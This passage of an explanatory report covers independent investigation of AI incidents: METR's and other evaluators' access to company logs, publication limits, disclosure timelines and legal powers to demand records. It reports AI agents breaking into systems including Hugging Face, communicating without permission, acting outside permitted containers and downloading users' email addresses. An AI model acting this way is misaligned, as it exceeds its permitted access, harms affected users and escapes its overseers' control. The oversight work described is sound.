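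METR also wants investigators to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. METR accepts that a narrower first investigation can establish basic facts sooner, which fairly describes what happened at OpenAI.

Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. METR's access to transcripts from other periods may matter even more. The first three Claude incidents began in April, so an investigation limited to their dates would have excluded the January break-in, which Anthropic found only because it was gathering transcripts for METR. A request for broad data can therefore be useful even before the outside investigator reads any of it. How well the agreement works will become clear only when METR publishes its findings.

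Giving investigators wide access doesn't guarantee that the public sees the evidence. For METR's separate report on Anthropic's research, the company supplied results from unreleased models and let METR interview staff over eleven weeks. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

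### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could know which logs exist before an incident, and wouldn't have to negotiate for access to them during one.

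Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that Anthropic will pay for the work. Evaluators said in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR, by contrast, is funded by donations and takes no fees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

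Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. Faculty has the closest commercial ties to Anthropic of the evaluators, and if it counts as a new firm, it would also have the least freedom to publish. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

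OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with four organisations:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal models |
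| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of an employee's access. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which staff they can speak to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, which isn't part of the first phase.

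Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which is better than redacting without explanation. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee told Apollo that a colleague had dismissed an alert, as OpenAI's staff did in June, and no log recorded this. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and that this limited its conclusions.

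Employees also have to feel free to talk, because an interview with a frightened employee is poor evidence. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

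### How long discovery and disclosure took

An investigation can start only after someone notices that there is something to investigate. All dates are from 2026:

| Case | When it happened | When the agents' operator found out | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public a day later |
| First three Claude incidents | From April | 23–24 July | The public on 30 July |
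| Early Opus 4.6 incident | January | August | The public on 9 September |
| Bushfire data in New South Wales | June | 29 September | The state government about two days later |

Most of the delay came before discovery, and once the companies knew, they usually disclosed within days or weeks. The nine-day figure for the Hugging Face attack makes OpenAI look faster than it was, because one of its teams had seen agents communicating without permission in late May but hadn't escalated it. In the January case, a company that deleted its transcripts after six months would have had no evidence left to find.

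### Reasons for keeping logs closed

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. The Opus 4.7 transcript comes from a run in which the model downloaded real users' email addresses, so publishing it carelessly could harm those users again. Transcripts of a break-in can also contain working passwords and instructions for repeating the attack. Evaluators who keep copies become targets too. METR had two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

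These reasons justify limiting what investigators publish or take home, but not what they may read. Having investigators read the logs on the company's premises addresses most of the risk. Anthropic's release of the full Mythos 5 transcript shows that even publication is sometimes possible.

Trade secrets are harder, because the same facts can be commercially valuable and necessary for judging a risk. OpenAI redacted some of what Wijk and colleagues wrote about how the research model was trained and used, details that might help explain why it attacked. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the cuts to METR's November report in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the missing details could show other developers how to go faster. That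 argument is reasonable for a report on research speed, but would be much weaker for a record of which servers an agent broke into. Where a cut is justified, a second evaluator could read the unredacted evidence and publish whether it agrees with the first.

According to Reuters, the companies are also discussing whether to have employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and whether to bar evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Having employees watch evaluators might make staff less candid, and the bar would be awkward for METR, which works with both companies.

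### What a government can demand

Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, shows how little a request without legal force can achieve. He led a letter to Anthropic on 10 August that asked for the logs of the first three incidents and put a series of questions. Anthropic answered on 24 August without releasing the logs. In his reply of 2 September, Casar listed what was still open, including:

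- how often in the past year an internally used model had acted outside its permitted container, and whether Anthropic had told anyone
- which of Anthropic's systems a compromised model could reach
- which period, models and types of test the 141,006 searched runs covered
- whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, whether network logs existed, and whose job it was to read them

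The last question is especially good because network logs could confirm or contradict the transcripts. Casar also objected that nobody outside Anthropic could test its claim that its usual safeguards would have prevented the incidents. A week later Anthropic published its longer assessment, which answered some of his questions, but the company chose when and in what form to answer them.

A single member of Congress can't compel an answer, but a committee can issue a subpoena. The Federal Trade Commission and prosecutors in a criminal case can legally demand documents. Tom's Guide reports that the Commission is investigating the AI companies, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. All these powers depend on an authority opening a case and knowing what to ask for.

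Duties to report are narrower. Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The New York Times that reporting such incidents is still voluntary, and he supports bills to change that. California does require large developers to report certain critical safety incidents, but its definition mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face may not qualify. The White House accord of September is also voluntary. It commits its signatories to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes.

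The EU has gone further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and lets the European Commission request information and examine the models. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers the logs of a research model it never meant to release, even though that model caused most of the damage.
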